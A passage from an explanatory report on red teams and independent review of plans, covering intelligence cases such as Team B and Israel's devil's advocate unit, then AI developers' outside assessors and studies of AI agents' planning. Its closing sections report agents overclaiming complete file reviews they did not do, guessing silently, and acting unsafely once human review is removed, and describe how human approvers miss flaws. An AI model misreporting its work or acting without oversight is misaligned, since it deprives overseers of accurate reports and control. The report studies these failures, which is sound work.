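A clearer example of plan criticism comes from US Central Command, which plans American operations in the Middle East. Gerber served on its red team in 2012 and 2013, when the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after international troops left and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

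Judged by later events, these were valid risks that the plans had left out. However, Gerber chose the two examples with hindsight. A team that disputed every assumption would get some right, and Gerber doesn't report how many of this team's other challenges were mistaken.

Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, argues that the Army should put trained red team members in units down to battalion level. Oren draws on doctrine, interviews and historical cases. A retired general, for example, credits red-team analysis with helping the 1989 invasion of Panama succeed. The cases don't show what would have happened without the red team. The Army withdrew funding from the red team school in October 2021, and a search of its personnel system in September 2024 found only 235 red team positions across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve.

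### Testing the techniques

Intelligence agencies use many of the same tools, which they call *structured analytic techniques*. These include assumptions checks, analysis of competing hypotheses, devil's advocacy, alternative scenarios and "Team A/Team B" exercises, in which two groups argue for rival conclusions. US agencies began using them much more after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Yet *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved their analysis.

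For a pilot study at the research organisation RAND, Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence documents and looked for signs of the techniques.

| Documents | Number read | Number showing use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

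The papers that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than those that didn't, which tended to give a single forecast and assume that current trends would continue. One CIA paper did roughly what an approver would want from a red team: it identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for each, and explained what would follow if it were wrong.

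Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy, so none of this shows that the techniques made analysts more accurate. The wider range of outcomes is partly true by definition, because writing alternative scenarios requires describing alternatives. A paper with four futures is also more likely to include the real one than a paper with a single forecast, even if the analysts chose the four badly. Analysts may also have picked the techniques for topics where many outcomes already seemed possible. And the researchers judged quality themselves, knowing which papers had used a technique. They offered the pilot to demonstrate how a larger study might work, not to settle whether the techniques help.

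The few earlier experiments they list had mixed results. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004, researchers found that the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without a professional intelligence background. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported two experiments in which developing scenarios made predictions worse.

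Two advocates of the techniques, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. This defence is reasonable when the reviewer's aim is to find omitted risks. A scenario that leads someone to telephone the pharmacy is useful even if it also makes everyone overestimate the chance of trouble. But the approver should get the probabilities from another source, such as the record of similar migrations.

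Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more favourable. It evaluates 12 core techniques, partly through a systematic review of a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence that three of them work: the analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Conflict tended to improve analysis, which agrees with the management experiments on devil's advocacy. Working face to face reduced creativity, which supports having red team members write their lists alone before they meet.

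Coulthart also found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against each hypothesis. This casts some doubt on the analysis of competing hypotheses, which ranks explanations by their inconsistencies with the evidence. An experiment supported the findings on evidence and face-to-face work, but only 21 graduate students took part. A technique that helps people produce ideas or choose between explanations may not help them find valid risks that a plan omits.

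In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts often told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long, but Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use. Analysts who had training in the techniques, or who thought them valuable, were more likely to use them.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*. Most of the techniques aim to correct a bias in one direction, and nobody checks whether they push people too far in the other. Suppose the hospital's planners give the migration a 90% chance of finishing by Monday, when 70% of similar migrations do. If a red team's long list of dangers brings their estimate down to 50%, it is still 20 points off, but now too low. In a list of risks, overcorrection would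 appear as false alarms, which take up time that planners need for the real risks.

Chang and colleagues also question whether breaking a problem into small parts makes judgments more consistent. The British handbook's sample grid for competing hypotheses has eight rows of evidence and four columns of explanations, so an analyst has to make 32 judgments. If one explanation has three inconsistencies and another has four, changing a single mark can produce a tie. Two careful people might fill in the grid differently, even though it looks more objective than an expert's hunch. A red team can check for this with little effort by having two members complete the grid separately. If they rank the explanations in different orders, the team shouldn't give the approver either ranking as a finding.

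## Independence, authority and findings that are ignored

A red team can do careful work and change nothing, because it answers to the people it criticises or because nobody has to reply to it. Calling a review "independent" doesn't settle the matter, since the word covers at least five things:

- *Selection:* who picks the reviewers and who can replace them.
- *Access:* what the reviewers may read and whom they may question.
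- *Assumptions:* whether they already believe what the planners believe.
- *Reporting line:* who receives the findings, and whether anyone can soften them first.
- *Duty to answer:* whether somebody has to respond to each finding before the plan goes ahead.

Suppose the hospital hires an outside consultant to review the weekend migration. The review looks independent because nobody on the staff has power over the consultant, but the software supplier recommended them. The contract covers only the new system, which rules out questions about the pharmacy. The consultant has worked mostly for offices that close at weekends, and assumes that a quiet weekend is a safe one. The report goes to the project manager, who gives the approver a two-line summary, and nobody has to reply to the findings.

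Intelligence agencies have tried several times to set up independent review, often after a disaster, and three of these attempts show where it can fail.

### The challenge mechanism of 1974

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Two days earlier, the American intelligence agencies had jointly reported that a major war was unlikely. Even on the day of the attack, the CIA wrote in its bulletin that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's cautious president. William Colby, who had become Director of Central Intelligence a month before the attack, accepted that the agencies had failed more in interpreting facts than in collecting them. He wanted their analysis to include an "automatic challenge" to the consensus.

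By January 1974 Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, General Daniel Graham, had tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. In November a review division finished a longer study, *A Proposal for a "Challenge Mechanism" for the Intelligence Community*. The division had mainly interviewed the officers in charge of national estimates and past and present managers of the offices that wrote intelligence papers, because no scheme could work without their cooperation. But the scheme would challenge these same people's work, and most of them opposed a permanent one.

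Some of their objections were good. One manager argued that the role drives an advocate to ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. Nemeth's experiments later gave some support to the worry about role-playing. Another manager asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who headed the estimates officers, thought a second opinion would confuse policymakers. Others said that many papers were too urgent for the procedure, or that analysts should be questioning each other's judgments anyway.

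The worry about confusing readers is reasonable when a policymaker receives two rival forecasts and has no way to choose between them. It is weaker when reviewers report omitted risks. If they report that the pharmacy may depend on the old system, the approver only needs to have someone check whether it does, and doesn't have to decide whose forecast to trust.

The study set out options ranging from an occasional challenger to an office as large as the whole group of estimates officers. Its authors observed that the options least likely to have a real impact were generally the ones managers found most acceptable. An approver could use this remark as a rough warning sign. If the planners are entirely comfortable with the way their plan will be reviewed, the review may be too weak to trouble them. (The reverse doesn't follow, because planners can also hate a review for being incompetent.)

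Richard Shryock, who ran the division, thought a challenger's different perspective mattered more than extensive knowledge. He wanted someone who lacked the professionals' preconceptions and did not read all the current intelligence. Full access can therefore weaken a reviewer's fresh perspective, since reviewers who read everything the planners read may come to think as they do. A blind first pass reduces this problem.

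In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. Carver would normally appoint a devil's advocate only for a paper shared between agencies that met at least one of these conditions:

1. It was unusually significant for American interests and policies.
2. Its judgments were clearly controversial.
3. Its estimates, if wrong, would probably have very important and harmful effects on American attitudes and policies.

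The advocate would be a senior officer from one of the agencies, who would argue the dissenting case throughout the paper's preparation and collect the views of other dissenters. If a mistake could do very serious damage, the Director or the board of agency heads would get a written report.

The conditions on significance and harm make sense because they would reserve reviews for judgments with high stakes. The condition about controversy is a mistake, because a controversial judgment already has critics, and the trouble in October 1973 was that hardly anyone disputed the judgment. The written report would have given the advocate a strong reporting line, but Carver, whose officers were responsible for the estimates, would have decided when to appoint an advocate and who it would be. That same month Carver had told Wilson that an elaborate, formal mechanism was not the best way to deal with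 the problem.

No record of a decision by Colby has been found. Other offices took on parts of the task over the following years, including a panel of senior reviewers from 1977. But a later Director, George Tenet, didn't order the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally until September 2001, two days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. This small unit outside the main analytic offices was much like one of the possibilities discussed in 1974. The agencies had had workable designs for 27 years, so a shortage of ideas can't explain the delay.

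### Team B, 1976

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the president, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates were underrating Soviet nuclear forces. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, had put off the board's request for a rival analysis, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three panels of outside experts, together known as Team B, received the data that the official analysts used. One panel examined missile accuracy, another examined air defences, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives.

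The board had reason for concern. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the official forecasts of the mid-1960s were far too low. The 1966 estimate for mid-1976 was 800 to 1,200 Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the actual number was 1,601.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take on the technical questions and said that the technical panels "clearly made a constructive contribution". But the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the committee concluded that the panel's composition had determined the outcome in advance. Members of the advisory board, which already thought the estimates too mild, had helped choose the panels. The objectives panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although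 the board and the Director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one.

The objectives panel's instructions were biased in the same direction. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the panel's mandate as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested. Capable people can make a good case for many different conclusions. Although the instructions called for advocacy, the panel presented its conclusion more as a judgement, writing that the Soviet programmes left "little reasonable doubt" that the leadership wanted the greatest possible superiority.

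The Senate committee did not try to decide who was right. Garthoff, writing after the government had declassified most of the records, concludes that virtually all of the objectives panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the panel's specific corrections always exaggerated the threat.

| What the objectives panel expected or feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
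| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| Upgrading of SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | No SS-20 was upgraded |
| Military growth that the civilian economy would not hold back | Leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The panel even found it ominous that nobody had evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound. Reviewers can't be proved wrong if they treat both evidence and a lack of evidence as support for their view.

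Garthoff openly sides with the CIA's analysts, which is a reason to discount the harsh tone somewhat, but the bomber count doesn't depend on tone. Garthoff also doesn't cover the missile-accuracy and air-defence panels, so their better reputation rests on how well they worked with the official analysts and is little evidence that their conclusions were correct. These panels may also have had an easier job, because two groups arguing about a radar's range can at least agree on which measurements would settle it, while members' prior beliefs can influence their judgment of a foreign leadership's intentions much more.

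The correction also came late. The official estimates of the 1960s had been too low, but from 1974 to 1986 every annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. On that measure at least, the estimates were already too high when the panel pushed them higher. Chang and colleagues warn about this kind of overcorrection.

Three senators added their own views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the panel was meant to be one-sided. He argued that if official committees drift towards consensus, it makes sense to pick people who disagree with them, and that those who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two opposing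 arguments without deciding which is correct.

Moynihan's defence fits the experiments on sincere dissent, but it justifies using dissenters as a source of objections for others to check, not accepting their conclusions as the better estimate. Wallop also had a point, since a one-sided panel can be right. Nobody could check most of the forecasts in 1978, but later checks went against the side Wallop was defending.

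The objectives panel was independent of the CIA in most of the usual ways. Its members came from outside, saw the secret data, wrote their own report and debated the official analysts face to face. They were much less independent of the advisory board, which wanted a more pessimistic answer. So an approver should ask whom a reviewer is independent *of*. A consultant hired by a hospital's finance director in the hope of stopping the migration is independent of the planners but not of the director, and will probably find many faults in the plan.

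The committee proposed to keep using outside critics but to choose broadly representative groups and supervise them more strictly. That might not have been enough. Ten years after Team B warned of a Soviet Union confident enough to challenge the West directly, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening country and proposing radical disarmament. Garthoff remarks that a more imaginative "Team C" had been needed in 1976. The committee had noticed part of the problem in 1978, when it criticised both sides for concentrating on military hardware and neglecting the wider world. Two groups can disagree strongly and still overlook the same possibility.

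### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israel drew a more lasting lesson from the 1973 war than the United States did. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed leaders' attachment to the belief that Egypt would never start a war it couldn't win. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article, traces Ipcha Mistabra, military intelligence's devil's advocate unit, to the commission's recommendation. The unit still existed fifty years after the war, though according to the article it had shrunk to a handful of staff.

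On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. About 1,200 people died in Israel over the next few days, and the attackers abducted 251, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025).

The head of the devil's advocate unit had issued four warnings in the preceding weeks, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer wrote notes on 21 and 26 September that went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government, spoke at an annual intelligence assessment on the 26th, and made the case again the next day at a debate before the head of military intelligence. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel's growing ties with Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority were changing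 the group's situation. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, which Israel's Channel 12 reported. By then, everybody in Israeli intelligence had a motive to show that they had seen the attack coming. Still, an inquiry could easily check the claim, since the notes were dated and went to many recipients.

A more serious reservation is that the officer forecast a "confrontation", which could have meant rocket fire. Army intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure, at every military and political level, was not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. A commander who fully believed the officer might have moved more rocket defences south and left the border fence as it was. The unit had found a flaw in an assumption but, as far as the letter shows, had not identified the risk that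 followed from it.

Other people had evidence of how the attack would be carried out. Nearly a year earlier, Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for a cross-border assault, known as "Jericho Wall", and dismissed it as aspirational. Conscripts who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, reported fighters practising attacks on border posts and mock-up tanks. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email that a signals intelligence sergeant sent within about two weeks of the attack, warning that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A senior officer responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

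The head of the unit had an argument about why Hamas might soon want to fight, and the sergeant had evidence of how it would do so. The argument and the evidence would have strengthened each other. This looks like a hidden profile like the one in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, except that here rank, as well as agreement, kept the information from being combined. The Cipher Brief's article mentions a border sentry who was threatened with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

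The assumption behind these reactions was also common outside the army. According to Jones and Pinfold, the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television drama about undercover soldiers, had rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the Gaza fence.

### Why the warnings did not count

Hanauer and Connell mostly blame leaders, who moved intelligence resources away from Gaza and would not question their beliefs about Hamas. They add that Israeli intelligence had few ways to challenge established assumptions credibly. Jones and Pinfold argue that the warnings never had enough influence to change those assumptions while the priorities of the Prime Minister's Office stayed the same. *Early Warning Revisited*, a study on the army's own website, finds that intelligence and the senior command both failed to notice that their ideas about Hamas were no longer correct.

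In February 2025, the Israeli army published partial findings from its own investigation into the Hamas attack. A military official said they showed a "complete failure" to prevent it (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). A summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review of estimates among the causes. The army had kept a unit for this purpose for decades, but having an office that criticises estimates evidently does not mean that anybody has to defend them.

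By the officer's account, the unit did well on several of the five parts of independence. Its head didn't share the prevailing assumption, and the notes reached people who could act on them. The Times of Israel describes notes, a speech and a debate, but nobody who was required to respond, so the recipients could carry on as before.

A duty to answer might not have prevented the failure. A general who was certain that Hamas was deterred could have met it by writing one sentence saying so. Requiring the general to state what evidence would show the belief to be wrong, and who would look for it, would have helped more. Rehearsals for an assault on the border would have been obvious evidence to look for, and the sentries had already reported some. Authority to act isn't enough either. The game developers who ran pre-mortems on their own designs had full power to simplify them, but few did.

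In fairness to the people who ignored the notes, a unit whose job is to disagree will often be wrong. Suppose it disputes 20 assessments a year, and only one assessment a year is seriously mistaken. Even if the unit always catches that one, 19 of its 20 notes will be false alarms, and busy readers will learn to skim them. To judge whether setting aside the September notes was unreasonable, an inquiry would also need to read the unit's notes from earlier years. It could ask whether the officer had marked these warnings as more than routine dissent, which four attempts in a week would suggest.

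No such inquiry has happened. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission on the third anniversary of the attack, and that critics of the government warned that delay makes it more likely that evidence will be lost and testimony confused. The public record therefore depends heavily on leaks, journalism and the army's investigations of itself, which is why Jones and Pinfold call their findings partial.

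The army has held individuals responsible. In September 2026 it dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). The officer has filed objections to being personally blamed (Israel National News, 2026, *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*). Even if the dismissal was justified, it does not address the problem of warnings that nobody was required to answer.

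Reform proposals differ over which part of independence to strengthen. The government backed a bill to create a devil's advocate unit that would report directly to the prime minister, according to The Times of Israel's *Ministers back bills creating new intelligence oversight body, banning ‘enemy’ flags*. Dissenting views would reach the prime minister more directly. But if Jones and Pinfold are right about the Prime Minister's Office, the unit would answer to the same office that the fixed priorities came from.

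The Cipher Brief's article recommends training all analysts in techniques such as devil's advocacy, so that agencies don't depend on lone contrarians. American managers made a similar argument in 1974, that questioning judgments was everybody's job, and it helped to leave no one specifically responsible for doing so. The article's other suggestion, a channel like the US State Department's "dissent channel", seems more promising. Junior staff can use the State Department's channel to send contrary views to senior leaders without fear of retaliation. In Israel, a similar channel would have given the sergeant a way to get the warnings past the officer who considered them imaginary.

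### Outside assessors at AI developers

AI companies have recently begun to let outside reviewers work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

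OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Anthropic likens its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison fits the assessors' access, the part of independence that outsiders most often lack. It fits their selection less well, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas these assessors work under agreements with the companies they assess. An agreed scope also matters in the search for omitted risks, as the hospital's consultant found with the pharmacy. Because METR works at both companies, it can notice a danger at one and look for it at the other, but anything it tends to overlook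 may go unnoticed at both.

Reviewers' right to publish partly makes up for the company having no duty to answer them. Generals could ignore two internal notes without anyone outside knowing, but a company that ignores a published finding has to expect questions about it. Redactions and delays weaken this pressure. A risk the developer failed to mention may well involve confidential details, and without them readers may be unable to tell whether it is serious. If the company delays publication until after a model's release, the warning comes too late to affect the decision to release it. It would help if reviewers stated in each report how many passages the company had removed and how long it had delayed publication.

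Both announcements were less than two months old in early December 2026. The best evidence that such arrangements work would be a published review that identifies a valid risk missing from the developer's own assessment. It would be more convincing if, before reading that assessment, the assessors had written down the risks they expected.

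## What AI planners leave out and human approvers miss

Most of the evidence so far concerns plans that people wrote. An AI agent's training data probably covers more failed migrations than any hospital engineer has seen, but the studies give little reason to count on the agent to leave fewer risks out of a plan, or on the person who approves the plan to catch the missing ones. Most of these studies test how agents act and what they report afterwards, so applying them to plans takes an inference. Nobody appears to have published a direct test comparing the risks that agents declare in their plans with the risks those plans carry.

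### Knowing about a danger and noticing it

A language model will readily answer yes when asked whether it is risky to delete files without checking what they are. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize the same danger in the middle of a job. They gathered 328 records of agents doing something risky with simulated tools, such as clearing a full disk without asking which files mattered. They made three tests from each record and gave them to nine models.

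| Test | What the model had to do | Range of pass rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judge a short general description of the situation and the action | 98.5–99.7% | 99% |
| Identification | Judge the detailed record of the same events | 60.4–88.4% | 78% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky action and act safely | 4.9–25.6% | 13% |

The danger is the same in all three tests, so the falling scores suggest that models often fail to apply knowledge they have. If asked whether two systems running side by side can send duplicate reminders, the hospital's agent would probably answer yes.

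The individual percentages need more caution. Every case was risky, so a model could pass the first two tests by always answering "yes". Llama 3.1 8B, a very small model, spotted 85% of the risks in the detailed records while GPT-4 spotted 60%, which may only mean that Llama answers "yes" more readily. The execution test began at points where an earlier agent had gone wrong and counted only a top safety score from an AI evaluator as a pass, so the 13% does not estimate how often agents act safely in everyday work.

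Tang and colleagues also tried two remedies on eight models. Written safety guidelines raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14% to 45%. The average reached 69% with a separate verifier that criticised each action before the agent took it. The verifier was the same model as the agent and had no extra knowledge, so the gain must have come from giving the model a different task.

The nine models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all now far behind the best. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including the much newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They stopped each of 1,249 simulated jobs just before a decision and asked the model what it would do next. In one job, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The researchers replaced the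 video-editing software running on it with an intensive-care monitor.

The leading models acted unsafely in only 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, but in 27–40% when there was none and they should have stopped, asked or suggested something else. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, acted unsafely in 58–83% of the cases with no safe way. Models that acted unsafely most often did as asked while showing no sign of noticing the risk. But Llama 3.1 8B acted unsafely about half the time even after spelling out the harm that would follow.

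The newer models look better than the older ones, but the two studies used different cases and different pass marks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The AI judges in the newer study also agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether an action was safe.

Shang and colleagues took 86 cases that models had handled safely and removed any chance for someone to review the action before it took effect. The models then acted unsafely in 45 of them. For example, models that had withheld customers' personal data sent it out once the user had given permission in advance and become unavailable. This result bears directly on plan approval, because an approver who signs off the hospital's plan on Friday afternoon and goes home creates much the same conditions.

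### Missed dependencies and silent guesses

*LPS-BENCH*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to planning because it tests agents on long jobs in which an early decision can cause trouble later. They ran 13 agents on 570 cases. Some cases involved an attacker, but four kinds of case involved only an ordinary user with an ordinary request.

| What can go wrong | Safe runs, average of 13 models | Safe runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (best overall) |
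|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooks a dependency or does steps in a harmful order | 28.7% | 61.8% |
| It follows the wording and ignores what the user obviously wants | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| It guesses at something the user left unclear | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| It wastes time or resources | 40.9% | 95.5% |

The hospital's rollback deadline belongs in the first row, but the third row is the most striking. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" and pay with the card "we used last time". Nobody has told the agent who the product leads are, and the account has several saved cards. A careful assistant would ask, but the agents mostly guessed and carried on. In a written plan, a guess like this becomes an unstated assumption, for example that no other system uses the appointments.

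These rates don't show how often agents guess in everyday use, because the researchers decided which gaps were serious enough to require a question and sent back cases that seemed too easy. Individual models' scores may also be unstable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe in 4 of 68 runs (5.9%), but when the researchers reran ten of the cases where it had guessed, it was safe in 60% of them. The models are also about a year old or more. Still, low scores across 13 models from several companies are unlikely to be due to chance, and an instruction to pause and ask the user when something was unclear brought only limited and uneven gains.

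### Reports of work that agents did not do

AI agents can't warn of a danger described in a file they never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 recent models five reviewing jobs, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready to launch. The models included Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The files for each job were short enough for the model to take them all in at once.

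In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count as read. The most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, read every required file in only 47 of its 100 runs.

Smyth and colleagues class 80.4% of the incomplete runs as misleading. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent reported a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% to 96% across models. In the remaining fifth or so of incomplete runs, the agent reported that it had not covered everything. Smyth and colleagues compare each report with the log of what the agent read and draw no conclusion about intent.

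This study concerns final reports, but it seems fair to extend its findings to plans, because an agent that plans a migration also reads files and then describes what it found. If the hospital's agent writes that it has reviewed all the documents on connected systems, the approver has little reason to take this on trust. The study's rates may not apply here, though, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

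### People judging an agent's plan

Human approvers could make up for some of this if they trusted good plans more than bad ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as making a payment or booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, then carried it out. Three of the plans were sound, and the other three, all for the riskier tasks, had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to accept them unchanged.

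The researchers scored whether each person's trust matched the quality of the plan. The scores imply that participants who couldn't edit trusted the same share of flawed plans as sound ones, about 87%.

Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Editing helped a little with one flawed plan, which combined two actions in a single step and so made the agent miss a transaction. Nobody in the groups without editing got the right result on this task, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit. But participants also edited the sound plans, and made them slightly worse on average.

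The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. Its age matters less here than in the studies of planners, because this study tested how people reacted to particular plans. A modern agent would make fewer mistakes, but the rest might well be harder to spot.

### Why the errors get through

Three studies at Microsoft by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants, suggest why people accept flawed work. Participants checked a web-browsing agent's answers, not its plans. In the first study, they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

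In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw the work as a flowchart of steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. The result is still a little worrying for plan approval, because a plan looks much more like the flowchart than the list.

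For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface that linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary display. Accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 verdicts correct compared with 35. But participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suggest this may be because the interface put a green tick beside every requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. A countermeasure beside each declared risk could reassure an approver in the same way.

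A study of twelve people can show that a kind of mistake happens and record their accounts of how it came about, but it is too small to establish how common the mistake is or to rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, which covers anything from moderate harm to a large improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly better established, since its interval starts at 0.01, just above zero.

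A larger experiment found similar overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. These defects resemble omitted risks because nothing on the screen indicates them.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often too general to help. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might never have revealed this, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown it at once. A reviewer has the same difficulty when they ask whether the migration plan is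 safe instead of asking what happens to the pharmacy's list on Monday. In five other cases, the programmers produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

Success rates varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% describes these defects and not programmers in general. Practice or feedback may help. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They made about as many checks but targeted them better.

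Any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint, but if it holds, it would be a problem for anyone who approves mostly good plans.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting its actions. The users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of detection. Users who had already encountered a given failure thought it was easier to notice, perhaps because experience helps or because hindsight makes it look easy.

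### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask users to approve individual actions as well as the plan. Users who face many such requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called *approval fatigue*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review the evidence for it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that long use of automated systems also erodes the skills people need for oversight. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's data.

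Some of the available data come from asking users. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said that they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said that they choose "Always Allow" simply to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request told the user too little. It might show a short command that runs a script, for example, without showing what the script does. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

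This is good evidence that many people approve actions without examining them, although sixteen people's accounts of their own habits are a small sample, and a collection of mishaps can't show how often automatic approval does no harm. It is weaker evidence of fatigue, because the figures don't track whether the same person reads the hundredth request less carefully than the first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

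Sending fewer requests should help if people approve blindly because they are worn out, but not if the requests are uninformative, since people would then approve blindly even if they saw only one a day.

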